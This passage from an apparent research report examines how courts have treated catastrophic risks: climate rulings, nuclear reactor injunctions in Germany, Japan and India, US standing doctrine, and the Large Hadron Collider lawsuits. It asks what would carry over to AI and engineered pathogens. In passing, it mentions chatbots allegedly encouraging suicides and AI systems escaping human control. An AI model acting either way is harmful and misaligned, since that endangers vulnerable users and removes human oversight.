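The court also held that a state cannot avoid its duty by arguing that the causes of climate change are spread across the world. A state that stays out of the climate treaties is still bound, because customary law also requires it to prevent significant environmental harm. The court said that due diligence includes precaution and risk assessment.

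The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had published its own opinion earlier that month. It required "enhanced" due diligence from states, which means they must investigate climate risks thoroughly, set targets, supervise companies and keep the public informed. The court also recognised a right to a healthy climate, and held that international law absolutely prohibits conduct that could irreversibly damage the ecosystems on which life depends. That prohibition could in principle apply to other catastrophic technologies, but only if they threatened ecosystems, so it would seem not to cover a virus that killed only humans.

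Avila and colleagues, who are advocates, write that the International Court of Justice's opinion has been "quietly and pervasively taken up" in climate litigation. But judges can cite the opinion in rulings they would have made without it. The District Court of The Hague referred to it in January 2026, when it ruled that the Netherlands had failed to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and ordered the government to put binding emission targets into law. Dutch judges had already reached a similar result in Urgenda without the opinion.

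The opinions' effect on Norway is even harder to isolate. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held that before approving oil and gas extraction, states must assess the emissions from burning the fuel, including abroad, but found that Norway had not breached the Convention. On 13 November 2026 Norway's Supreme Court invalidated the approvals of three North Sea fields because officials had not considered those emissions. Drugmand (2026), in *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*, reported that the court based its decision on procedural errors and did not require the fields to shut down. Two of them are already producing, and the ministry will now reassess all three. Green (2026), in *Two-And-A-Half Steps Forward and Two Steps Back*, compared the judgment with the EU's rules on environmental assessment and found both advances and setbacks.

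### What happened after the wins

The Dutch government narrowly met the Urgenda target. Emissions in 2020 were about 25% below their 1990 level, but the pandemic and a mild winter contributed substantially to that result. The government had also closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam early. Parliament limited the output of the remaining coal plants from 2022, then lifted the limit that June after Russia cut gas supplies. By then the court's deadline had passed, and the order imposed no further requirements.

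A court can make a legislature set targets, but meeting them still depends on ordinary politics. The German parliament amended the climate act within months of Neubauer. It raised the 2030 target from 55% to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, which was more than the judges had demanded. In 2024 it weakened the act by dropping the requirement that a ministry whose sector missed its annual target produce an immediate plan to catch up.

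Switzerland has resisted more openly. In June 2024 both houses of parliament declared that the country had already done enough and accused the Strasbourg judges of activism. According to Greenpeace Schweiz, which supported the association, the Swiss government said six months after the judgment that it had complied and asked for the case to be closed. The Committee of Ministers, which is made up of representatives of European governments and supervises compliance with the court's judgments, refused to close it.

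In its first review in March 2025, the Committee credited Switzerland with a revised law that set climate targets up to 2030, Swissinfo reported. The Swiss parliament had passed that law a few weeks before the judgment, so the judgment can hardly have caused it. In September 2025, according to KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (2025), the Committee stopped insisting on a carbon budget and invited Switzerland to create a national body to monitor its progress. The government refused to set up such a body on 30 September 2026. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) treats this as part of a pattern of resistance going back to the judgment.

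The Committee kept the case open at its third review, in December 2026. *Council of Europe wants Switzerland to act on ECHR climate ruling* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Committee saw "certain risks" that Switzerland would miss its 2030 targets and set another review for December 2027 at the latest. *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (Greenpeace Schweiz, 2026) adds that Switzerland must now explain how it will monitor its climate policy without a council. The Committee can keep embarrassing Switzerland, but it can't write Swiss law, and by the campaigners' account it has already retreated from the carbon budget.

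Montana's legislature responded to Held by rewriting the state's environmental review law in 2025. Agencies must now assess emissions from some fossil fuel projects, but the assessment is only informational and is not grounds for refusing a permit. The legislature thus kept the review the claimants had won while ensuring that it would change little.

### What carries over to AI and engineered pathogens

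In the climate cases that claimants won, judges rarely had to choose between rival groups of scientists. The International Court of Justice noted that states agree that IPCC reports are the best available science. Governments also approve the reports' summaries line by line. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025. Thirty countries nominated advisers to it, so their governments would find it awkward to dismiss. According to the report, however, experts disagree widely about whether humans could lose control of AI, with some calling it implausible and others likely. A judge could rely on the report to hold that the risk needs investigation, but it would not give the judge a figure like the IPCC's 25%.

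No comparable assessment exists for engineered pathogens, so a court would have to hear the scientific dispute from the beginning. Scientists have argued since at least 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread between ferrets, over whether such experiments are worth the danger.

Judges in climate cases can also rely on the fact that warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. A court can start with a temperature limit, work out how much more the world can emit and ask what a country's fair share would be, although the appeal judges in the Shell case could not determine the company's share. AI regulators can measure the computing power used to train a model, and the EU's AI Act uses this to decide which models face stricter rules. But nobody knows whether halving that computing power would halve the risk of catastrophe or leave it unchanged, and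 better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less. If a court ordered a 25% cut in the probability of human extinction, nobody could tell whether the government had complied.

A judge could more easily set a target for conduct than for risk. A court could check whether a state has inspected every laboratory that works on enhanced pathogens, or tested every frontier model before its release, without knowing how much safer anyone is. The reasoning in Neubauer would be harder to adapt. The German judges had an emissions budget and could calculate when it would run out. A claimant who argued that letting dangerous AI spread today will force a later government into oppressive controls may well be right, but would be relying on a prediction about politics.

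Climate change is also already killing people. Greenpeace Schweiz cites an estimate of more than 50,000 heat deaths in European cities in the summer of 2026. The worst climate outcomes are still forecasts, but they would come from more of the same process, so a judge can treat present deaths as evidence about future ones. Pathogen leaks are weaker evidence. Smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham killed a woman in 1978, and an anthrax leak from a Soviet military site killed at least 66 people the following year, but neither started a pandemic. AI products have allegedly contributed to suicides, but those deaths are poor evidence for extinction, because a chatbot encouraging a vulnerable person is quite different from a system escaping human control.

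A claimant worried about AI may find it easier than a climate claimant to show that the state contributes to the risk, at least when suing the right state. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so governments could argue that their contribution made no difference, and courts had to develop the idea of partial responsibility to answer them. By contrast, a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. A single laboratory could start a pandemic, and the state that hosts the laboratory could not plausibly call its part negligible.

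Most people live outside the country where a risk originates, however. On the day of the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment, the European Court of Human Rights also rejected a complaint by six young Portuguese people against Portugal and 32 other countries. It held that the other countries were not answerable under the Convention for the effects of their emissions on people in Portugal. A French citizen who sued Britain over a British AI laboratory could expect the same result. If the same person sued France, the French government could reply that it doesn't control the laboratory.

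The host state could also argue that foreign competitors would limit the effect of restricting its own AI companies. When the Netherlands emits less, the atmosphere contains less carbon dioxide than it otherwise would, even if other countries do nothing. But if one country stops its companies from building a dangerous AI model and a rival country's companies build it a year later, the restriction may have delayed the danger by only a year. The appeal judges in the Shell case gave similar weight to competitors, and a government defending its AI policy would cite them.

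## What have courts done when asked to stop nuclear power as too dangerous?

Judges have ruled on the safety of nuclear reactors more often than on that of any other potentially catastrophic technology. A reactor has an owner, a licence and neighbours, so claimants avoid most of the arguments about shared causes that complicate climate cases. They still have to persuade a judge that the danger is too great to accept. The Swiss residents' cases at Strasbourg ended before the court decided that question, but courts in Germany, Japan and India have had to decide it.

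### Kalkar and residual risk

In December 1972 German authorities granted the first construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces more plutonium than it burns. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. He lost at first, but in 1977 an appeal court in Münster decided that parliament had never properly accepted the dangers of breeder reactors, and it referred the Atomic Energy Act to the Federal Constitutional Court.

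In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court agreed that only parliament could decide whether the country should have nuclear power, because the decision so deeply affects everyone's freedom and living conditions. But it held that parliament had already decided by passing the Atomic Energy Act. The court would not substitute its own view for politicians' judgment of whether breeder reactors would be useful or harmful, because there were no legal criteria for making such a prediction.

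The Act allowed a licence only if the operator took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The court had to decide whether this wording was too vague. It treated the vagueness as an advantage, because fixed safety rules go out of date, while this wording obliges the authorities to demand more as science advances. The court called this the dynamic protection of fundamental rights. If scientists consider a precaution necessary but engineers can't yet build it, the authorities must refuse the licence.

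The judges also considered the chance of an accident that no precaution would prevent. They said that a law demanding absolute safety would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any technology. The state had to rely instead on "practical reason". If the best available science and technology practically exclude a disaster, the remaining uncertainty is a residual risk that all citizens have to bear. The court held that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as the possible harm grows, but it gave no figures.

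This is still the most developed legal answer to the question of how safe is safe enough. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide when a disaster is practically excluded. The court gave that job to the executive, which it thought better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures. Kersten (2012) points out in *A Farewell to Residual Risk* that the judges themselves described knowledge based on experience as provisional, because the next experience may correct it; for a reactor, that experience may be a meltdown.

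As a safeguard, the court required all organs of the state to try to recognise dangers early, and said parliament may have to reconsider its decision if unforeseen developments undermine it. Germany's environment ministry (BMUV) still quotes this in *Constitution and Laws* as part of the benchmark for nuclear safety. But the Constitutional Court has never ordered parliament to close a reactor, and the pressure to reconsider has come from politics. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, builders finished the Kalkar reactor in 1985, but it never got an operating licence because the governing party of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991.

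After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all the country's reactors by the end of 2022. A government ethics commission had concluded that the accident changed how people perceived the risk, but not the risk itself. Kersten finds it paradoxical that a country could call nuclear power too dangerous and then accept it for another decade. When energy companies challenged the closures, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2016) largely upheld them. It held that parliament could change its mind without new scientific findings, but had to compensate the companies for some lost investments. The Kalkar duty has therefore mainly permitted parliament to act, rather than required it to.

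### Mülheim-Kärlich

The court's second important nuclear decision, in December 1979, concerned a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich on the Rhine. A woman who lived about seven kilometres away complained that officials had not consulted the public again before letting the builders depart from the original plans. The court ruled against her, but it held that the licensing procedure is itself one of the ways the state protects life, so an authority that ignores rules meant to protect the neighbours can violate their constitutional rights. Two dissenting judges would have ruled in her favour.

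Although she lost, the Federal Administrative Court later cancelled the plant's first permit because of a flaw in the licensing procedure. The builders had moved the reactor about 70 metres because of a geological fault, and the authority had not properly reassessed the danger from earthquakes. The court ruled in September 1988, about a year after the plant began commercial operation. Officials issued a new permit, but the courts cancelled that too, finally in January 1998. The plant never ran again.

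The 1998 judgment left judicial deference in place. Rülle-Hengesbach, a lawyer who challenged another German plant, at Biblis, cites it as confirming that the licensing authority assesses the risk and that courts can review its assessment only to a limited extent. A court can still ask whether the authority investigated enough to make an assessment at all. Badura, a constitutional lawyer, describes a milder remedy, in which neighbours seek protective conditions on a licence instead of its cancellation.

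In 1977 a German court in Freiburg tried to judge the engineering itself. It stopped a planned reactor at Wyhl because the design had no concrete shield to contain a burst pressure vessel. The judges accepted that a burst was extremely unlikely but thought the consequences too terrible to risk. Higher courts disagreed in 1982 and 1985, but by then local opposition was so strong that nobody built the plant.

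### Japan's injunctions

Japanese residents can sue a power company for threatening their "personal rights", which include life and health, or sue the government to cancel a reactor's safety approval. When suing the company, they can also ask for a provisional injunction, which takes effect immediately, whereas an ordinary judgment usually takes effect only after appeals end.

The leading test comes from a 1992 ruling by Japan's Supreme Court on the Ikata plant. Judges ask whether the safety standards, or the way officials applied them, were unreasonable. According to the ruling, as quoted in a later decision published by the Courts of Japan, the claimant formally bears the burden of proof, but the government must first show that its decision was reasonable, because it holds all the documents. In March 2025 a court in Nagoya accepted that residents up to 170 kilometres from the Takahama plant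 had standing to challenge its permits, according to the Ministry of Justice's *高浜原子力発電所１号機及び２号機運転期間延長認可処分等取消請求事件*.

#### Ohi

In May 2014 the Fukui District Court ordered Kansai Electric not to run reactors 3 and 4 at Ohi. According to JAIF, an industry association, the court found that an earthquake could cut off the cooling and that radioactive material could leak from spent fuel. The judges also had evidence that, five times in under ten years, earthquakes had exceeded the shaking that Japanese plants were designed for. They refused to weigh the cost of electricity against people's lives.

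The 2014 order never stopped a reactor, and both reactors were running again by the time a high court overturned it in July 2018. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the high court found the company had not underestimated the possible earthquakes. The court added that whether to abolish nuclear power was a question for politics.

Another group of residents challenged the safety approval. Under the regulator's guide, the variability of past earthquakes around their average had to be considered, and in December 2020 the Osaka District Court held that officials had failed to check this properly. The reactors kept running because the residents had not asked for a provisional injunction, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese court rejects safety approval of Ohi units*. The regulator deleted the clause about variability in June 2022. The Osaka High Court restored the approval in May 2026,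 according to Jiji Press' *Osaka High Court Backs Safety Approval for Oi N-Reactors*.

#### Takahama

Provisional injunctions had more effect at Takahama. In April 2015 the Fukui court barred reactors 3 and 4 from restarting because it considered the new, post-Fukushima safety standards too lax. Euronews (2015) reported that different judges at the same court lifted the order that December. The operator restarted the reactors early in 2016.

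Residents of neighbouring Shiga prefecture then went to court in Otsu because they feared that an accident would contaminate Lake Biwa, an important source of drinking water, according to Greenpeace's *Japanese court caves to nuclear industry* (2017). On 9 March 2016 they won an order that forced Kansai Electric to shut down a running reactor, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Who is qualified to determine nuclear plant safety*. The judges held that the company had not adequately explained why its precautions were sufficient, and did not themselves work out how strong an earthquake might be. The Osaka High Court lifted the injunction in March 2017, and BloombergNEF reported that Kansai Electric's shares rose 8.2% the next trading day.

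#### Ikata

In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court stopped reactor 3 at Ikata because of Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 kilometres away. The regulator's guide ruled out a site unless the chance of volcanic flows reaching it was sufficiently small. The judges thought the company could not show this, given the size of Aso's eruption about 90,000 years ago. Another panel of the same court lifted the order in September 2018. It reasoned that eruptions on that scale are so rare that society accepts the risk, since the government makes no preparations for them elsewhere.

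The Hiroshima panel accepted residual risk on a weaker basis than the court in Kalkar. The German judges asked what science could practically exclude, while the Hiroshima panel inferred that people accept the risk of giant eruptions because they don't prepare for them. But people may ignore eruptions because they can't prevent them, and they can still choose where to put a reactor.

The Hiroshima High Court stopped the same reactor again in January 2020, citing a possible active fault near the plant as well as the volcano. It reversed that decision in March 2021, as World Nuclear News' *Mixed court rulings for Japanese reactors* reported.

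#### Tokai No. 2

On the day of that reversal, a court in Mito ordered Tokai No. 2, a plant north-east of Tokyo, not to operate. Almost a million people live nearby, according to AP (2021). The court found no fault with the plant's protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, according to The Japan Times (2021), but held that nearby residents could not escape if that protection failed. *Judgement Handed down in Tokai Daini NPP Lawsuit*, which Ban wrote for an anti-nuclear group, describes the reasoning as based on "defence in depth", the principle that each layer of safety, the last of which is evacuation, must work even if the others fail.

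The order had no immediate effect because the plant had been offline since 2011. The operator appealed to the Tokyo High Court. According to JAIF, it argued that the evacuation plans were still being drawn up, so it was too early for a judge to assess them. But unfinished plans would be a better reason to delay restarting the plant than to ignore the problem.

The Mito ruling has an advantage over the others because the judges were not overriding an expert assessment. Japan's nuclear regulator reviews earthquake design but not evacuation plans. The judges could also see which local authorities had a workable evacuation plan without having to decide which seismologists were right.

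#### The cases of 2025 and 2026

Claimants have since lost repeatedly. In December 2025 the Otsu court, which had once shut down two reactors at Takahama, refused to stop seven reactors, including those two. Tuoi Tre News' *Court dismisses plea to shut down nuclear plants in Fukui* (2025) reported that the court could find no specific danger. Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Bid to Halt Western Japan N-Reactor* (2026) quoted a similar finding from a February ruling on Ikata. In July a Kyoto court rejected a claim against Ohi by about 3,400 people, who had raised concerns about the plant's foundations and the evacuation plans. The case had begun in November 2012, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Court Nixes Suit Seeking Halt of Oi Nuclear Plant* (2026).

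Some critics blame the way the judiciary is run. In Meiji University's *Courts follow the judgment framework established before the Fukushima nuclear disaster*, the former judge Hiroshi Segi traces the deference to a 1988 judicial conference, where officials of the Supreme Court's secretariat said that judges need only check whether a decision was rational, while respecting the agency's technical discretion. He argues that this advice influenced judges throughout the country. 中川 (2026), a lawyer for the Ikata plaintiffs, objects in *控訴理由書の勉強会* that a trial court copied the regulator's account of acceptable safety and devoted about two of the 484 pages of its judgment to the Fukushima accident. A simpler explanation for the deference is that most judges think the 1992 test is right.

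The test depends on the regulator having honest information. In September 2026 Chubu Electric withdrew its applications to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after an inquiry by outside lawyers, as Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart* reported. The inquiry followed a scandal over the company's handling of earthquake data. A judge who checks only whether officials reasonably assessed the data would probably not discover that the data were wrong.

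### When the regulator missed the danger

After the disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant, evacuees sued the Japanese state for not ordering better protection. In 2002 a government panel had warned that a large tsunami earthquake could occur off that coast. In 2008 the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had received a calculation that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, well above the height of the site.

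In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against them by three votes to one. The majority did not decide whether the state should have foreseen the tsunami. They reasoned that the state would probably have ordered a sea wall designed for the predicted wave, and that the real wave would have flooded the plant anyway because it was much larger and came from a very different direction. The dissenting judge thought the state could also have required watertight doors and other protection for the equipment inside.

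The European judges in Cannavacciuolo asked whether the warnings had been clear enough for Italy to act, whereas the Japanese majority asked whether the most obvious precaution would have worked. Under the Japanese approach, a state that ignores a warning can escape liability because the disaster was even worse than predicted, which creates a bad incentive for managing catastrophic risk.

Later courts have followed the ruling. In January 2026 the Supreme Court let stand eight high court judgments involving about 1,900 people, according to MEXT's *前回審査会（第 69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026). In September an Osaka court again found that regulation would hardly have prevented the accident. 张 reported in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026) that 221 people had claimed 2.9 billion yen from the state and TEPCO, and that the court awarded some of them about 90 million yen in total, all from TEPCO. Another 176 evacuees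 had settled with TEPCO in August and dropped their claims against the state. Their leader said they could not endure any more exhaustion, according to nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

### India's conditions

India's Supreme Court took a middle course in G. Sundarrajan v Union of India (2013). The case concerned the Russian-designed Kudankulam plant in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, on a coast hit by the 2004 tsunami. Local fishing communities had protested against the plant for years, and the protests grew after the Fukushima accident. Sundarrajan, an engineer and campaigner, argued that the plant should not open until the operator had put in place every safety measure that an official review had recommended after the accident.

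The judges accepted that the right to life in Article 21 of the Indian constitution protects people from unsafe reactors. But they treated the choice of nuclear power as national policy that was not for them to question. They described the country's need for electricity at length and relied on the expert bodies that had approved the plant. They concluded that the wider public interest outweighed the residents' fears, and that apprehension about what might happen could not stop a justified project.

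This approach is less careful than Kalkar. The German court would let people be exposed to a danger only if science could practically exclude it, whereas the Indian judges weighed the danger against the benefits of electricity. A large enough benefit could therefore justify a risk that nobody had reduced to a residual level. The Indian judges insisted on strict safety measures, but they had no threshold for when the remaining danger was too great.

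The judges attached fifteen directions to the judgment. The plant could not start until the regulator and operator had certified the quality of its components, which was a concern because Russian police had arrested an official of one supplier over substandard parts. They also required emergency drills, regular safety reports and plans for spent fuel, and asked the state to try to withdraw criminal cases against protesters.

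The reactor started up about ten weeks later. Campaigners complained that the authorities had not properly met the conditions, but they failed to stop the plant. Storing the spent fuel proved harder, and in 2018 the court gave the operator until April 2022 to build a storage facility. The directions gave the residents something to enforce, but they had lost most of their bargaining power once the plant was running.

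### Why some orders lasted

Later rulings overturned the decisions of the courts that judged the science most directly, in Freiburg, Fukui and Hiroshima. A higher court could almost always cite a regulator's review and ask why a few judges should know better. The claimants could not show that the accident they feared had happened, and each year of safe operation made their forecast look less convincing, even though a few safe years are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

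Court orders based on flaws in the regulator's process could also be overturned. In 2020 the Osaka court only required the regulator to follow its own guide, but its ruling was overturned on appeal. Officials in that case had assessed the earthquake risk and could argue that their calculation was cautious enough. At Mülheim-Kärlich, by contrast, the authority had not properly reassessed that risk after the builders moved the reactor, and the replacement permit did not fix the defect.

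Politics as well as legal reasoning affected how long the orders lasted. After Chernobyl, German governments were increasingly reluctant to rescue a troubled plant, while Japanese governments, after initially retreating from nuclear power, wanted to restart their reactors. The most durable judicial shutdown occurred in Germany, which was giving up nuclear power anyway.

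## Can a court act on a disaster that is unlikely, disputed and unprecedented?

Judges in the nuclear cases could draw on some experience, because reactors have melted down. Courts have no such experience with a disaster that has never happened and that most experts consider impossible. The best-documented example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would destroy the Earth. Opponents sued in the United States, Switzerland and Germany and at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but no judge decided whether the collider was safe.

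### When does a risk count as an injury?

American federal courts can hear only real disputes, so a claimant must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could put right. The injury has to be concrete, personal and "actual or imminent". Someone who fears a future disaster will find it hardest to show that the injury is imminent.

In Clapper v Amnesty International (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the US government monitor foreigners abroad. They thought officials would probably overhear their conversations with foreign contacts. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. The majority held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that this one depended on a chain of guesses about whom officials would target, which powers they would use and whether a judge would approve. Some claimants had paid to travel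 abroad and meet people in person, but the majority said they could not create standing to sue by spending money on precautions. The majority conceded in a footnote that the court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. Judges have since treated that as an alternative test, but the Supreme Court has never said how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., comes closest to giving a figure for how likely a harm must be. An environmental group objected that the EPA was letting farmers use too much methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The judges first dismissed the case because they considered the annual risk to any one member trivial. They changed their minds after the EPA's own expert told them that lifetime risk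 was a better measure. The EPA estimated that its decision gave a person a 1 in 129,000 lifetime chance of nonfatal skin cancer, and an industry group estimated 1 in 200,000. The environmental group had nearly half a million members, so the judges inferred that two to four of them would develop the cancer. That gave the group standing to sue, but it lost on other grounds.

The same court was much less receptive a year later, when a consumer group with 130,000 members asked for stricter rules on tyre-pressure warnings in cars. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). He saw a powerful argument that an increased risk of harm is never imminent, but earlier decisions prevented him from adopting it. He therefore required that the agency's decision substantially increase the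 risk and that the resulting total risk be substantial, and he asked the group for figures.

Public Citizen's statistician estimated that the weak rule raised a member's lifetime risk of dying in a crash by between 1.2 and 8.3 in 100,000. Even the lower figure exceeds the 1 in 129,000 that had been enough in the skin cancer case, and the risk here was of death. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless dismissed the case in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008) because it found the estimate unreliable. The statistician had included recalled tyres, which usually fail because of defects rather than low pressure. He had also ignored the 39% of cars in which the standard he preferred would have set off the warning later. A lawyer can't tell from these decisions what probability is enough, but can expect the other side's experts to attack the method behind any estimate.

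### A danger that everyone shares

A person can have standing even if many others suffer the same kind of harm. In the tyre case, Kavanaugh borrowed Justice Antonin Scalia's example of two people whose arms are burnt in the same accident, each of whom has a separate injury. By that reasoning, human extinction would be a personal injury to each of about eight billion people.

Kavanaugh worried that almost every government decision slightly raises or lowers somebody's risk, so if a slight increase were enough to sue, "virtually any citizen" could challenge virtually any decision. He also did not think a group could fix this by adding up its members' claims, since each of 130,000 remote claims is still remote. This is hard to reconcile with the skin cancer case, in which the judges had added up members' claims in just that way.

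Adding up the members' individual risks works for skin cancer because people get it more or less independently. If half a million people each have a 1 in 129,000 chance of falling ill, the chance that at least one of them does is about 98%. But extinction kills everybody or nobody. If its probability is 1 in 129,000, the chance that the group contains a victim is also 1 in 129,000, however many members it recruits. A court that looks for a likely victim will therefore recognize a danger that is sure to hurt a few people more readily than one that might kill them all.

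The most pessimistic forecasts would pass a purely numerical test, since a 1 in 100 chance of human extinction is about 1,300 times the risk that was enough in the skin cancer case. But judges who rejected an estimate because it included recalled tyres are unlikely to accept a philosopher's guess about the end of humanity, for which there are no data. Climate claimants can point to harm that has already begun, which is why the judges in Juliana accepted that some of the claimants in that case were injured. State courts, including California's, have their own rules on standing.

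### The collider cases

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer living in Hawaii, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in the federal court in Honolulu without lawyers. The court's decision in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) lists three ways they thought the collider could destroy the Earth. It might create a small black hole that would swallow the planet, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Or it might produce a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle that could set off another runaway reaction.

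CERN, the European organisation that owns the collider, was one of the defendants, but the claim relied on an American statute, the National Environmental Policy Act. The Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action". The US government had contributed $531 million towards the collider's $5.84 billion cost and was a non-voting observer on CERN's council. The claimants also invoked the European precautionary principle, but Judge Helen Gillmor rejected it at the hearing because it was not part of American law.

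The judge dismissed the rest of the case on 26 September 2008. According to Computerworld's *Downed hadron collider faces 21m repairs*, she reasoned that a contribution of less than 10% of the cost was not a major federal action. Cuniberti (2008), in *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, noted that she had not decided whether the two men had standing or whether they could sue in a state court. The law professor Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), praised her for taking the claim seriously. She described it as a disagreement among scientists that was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it was a matter for politics.

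The collider wasn't running by then, because it had broken down less than two weeks after it was switched on. Sancho still called the lawsuit a success and said it had pressured CERN into a safety study. According to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*, a CERN spokesman called this "absolute nonsense" and said the organisation had begun its safety reviews years earlier.

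Wagner appealed, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed his case in August 2010 in a five-paragraph ruling, which Symmetry reprinted in *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010). The court gave two grounds, which Zyga (2010) quotes in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*. First, Wagner had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm", which does not count as an injury. Second, the United States did not control CERN, so the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to an American agency's failure to write an environmental study.

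The second ground is stronger. If the Department of Energy had written the study, CERN could have read it and switched the machine on anyway. A brief that the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) filed for a group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, argued similarly that withdrawing the American contribution would not have stopped the project. The first ground is closer to an assertion, because the judges did not explain how likely the end of the world would have to be before fear of it stopped being speculative.

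CERN was very hard to sue. Its agreements with Switzerland and France prevent officials from searching its buildings or archives and protect it from lawsuits in both countries, which is why a Swiss court dismissed a claim in 2008. CERN must offer some way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration, but Johnson found no opponent who had tried this and doubted it would help because CERN would control the procedure. He thought an American court could hear a case against CERN, which has no immunity in the United States and relies on computers at Fermilab, a laboratory in Illinois. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order an emergency halt in a brief email that gave no reasons.

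### What the German court required of a claimant

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, avoided the immunity problem by suing Germany, one of CERN's member states. She wanted the government to press CERN to keep the collider's energy at the level of older machines until observations had disproved the warnings. After losing in two lower courts, she complained to the Constitutional Court that Germany was failing to protect her life.

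The order of the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) took its principles from Kalkar, and as stated they favoured the complainant. An "apocalyptic" result of a scientific project must be practically excluded, judged by current science and technology. If there is a plausible way for such a disaster to happen, and scientists are discussing it or cannot completely rule it out, the state has to take precautions. If the state is taking part in the project, it has to stop doing so.

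But the court did not accept her complaint for decision, because she first had to show that there was a danger. She had to explain coherently how the disaster would happen, and citing a few people's warnings was not enough. Otherwise, the judges said, officials could not distinguish the warnings they must investigate from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies". *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes their conclusion that she could not give "a coherent account" of how the disaster would happen.

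It mattered that, according to the documents before the court, even the worried scientists claimed only that nobody had disproved their scenarios. Those scenarios depended on many uncertain assumptions, which most scientists thought were false. The court held that the government need not adopt every tenable scientific view, but must consider each one and gather the best information it can. If the government has done this, judges have no standard by which to replace its assessment with their own.

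The court was right to reject a duty to disprove every warning, because the only direct way to show by observation that the collider was safe at full energy was to run it at full energy. But a disaster that experts cannot completely rule out differs only slightly from one that nobody has disproved, and the court seems to have decided the matter by counting the scientists on each side. A claimant worried about advanced AI would do better under that approach, because AI experts disagree widely about the danger.

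### Multiplying a small chance by an enormous loss

If a claimant does get past these barriers, the judge has to weigh a very small probability against a very large harm. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, gave a formula for decisions of this kind in 1986, in a dispute over the distribution of surgical staplers. A judge should grant a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until trial, if

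*P* × (harm to the claimant) > (1 − *P*) × (harm to the defendant).

*P* is the probability that the claimant will win at trial. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing the injunction, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting it. Suppose a claimant has a 40% chance of winning and would lose $1 million without an injunction, while the defendant would lose $500,000 with one. The left side is 40% of $1 million, or $400,000, and the right side is 60% of $500,000, or $300,000, so the judge should grant the injunction.

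In a 2004 book on catastrophes, Posner put a price on the end of the world, though he did not use this formula. Johnson sets out the calculation, which Posner made when considering whether the US government should shut down an older collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island. Posner valued a human life at $50,000, multiplied by six billion people, and doubled the result to allow for future generations, which came to $600 trillion. Discounting for the delay before any disaster reduced this to $500 trillion. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, or about 1 in a million over ten years, so the expected loss was $500 million. He put the scientific benefits at $2.1 billion and the other costs at $1.7 billion, which left the collider with a net loss of $100 million.

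Posner valued a life at only $50,000 because he thought people would pay very little to avoid extremely small risks. Economists who study the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs estimate about $5 million. Johnson objects that a death is just as bad whether it was likely or not. He also shows that small changes in the assumptions reverse Posner's result. If the benefits are slightly higher and a life is valued at $35,000, he calculates that the Brookhaven collider is worth $1.1 billion. He seems to have forgotten Posner's doubling for future generations, but including it still gives about $950 million.

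The injunction formula is even more sensitive. The table shows how high *P*, the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, would have to be for the judge to grant an injunction if stopping the collider would waste its entire cost of $5.84 billion. It uses three valuations that Johnson discusses.

| How to value human extinction | Loss | Grant the injunction if the risk exceeds |
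|---|---|---|
| $50,000 a life, doubled for future people | $600 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| $5 million a life, present people only | $30 quadrillion | 1 in 5 million |
| $129,000 per year of life, for six billion people until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable | $3.87 septillion | 1 in 660 trillion |

If a court treats the end of the world as an infinite loss, any probability above zero is enough to justify preventing it. A claimant could then stop almost anything by describing a way for it to end the world, and the evidence about the risk would hardly matter.

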